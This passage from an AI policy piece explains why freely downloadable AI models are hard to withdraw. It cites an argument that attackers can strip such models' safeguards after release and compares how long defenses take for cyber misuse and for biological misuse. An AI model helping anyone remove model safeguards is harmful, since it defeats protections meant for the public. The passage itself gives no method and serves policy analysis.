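Freely downloadable models are also much harder to withdraw, because their developers publish the files needed to run them and anyone can keep a copy. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out in *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026) that attackers can remove such a model's safeguards, and that governments may have no way to fix the problem after release. Withdrawing a centrally run model achieves less if a downloadable one can do the same thing. Kimi K2.7 was among the models that found the same software weaknesses as Fable, and its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has released other Kimi models for download.

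When nobody can recall a model, safety depends on how fast people can build defenses against it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider Mythos a relatively easy case, because software companies with early access could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own products, perhaps within weeks. If a downloadable model helped people make biological weapons, the defenses would include vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for detecting new diseases, all of which take much longer to prepare.
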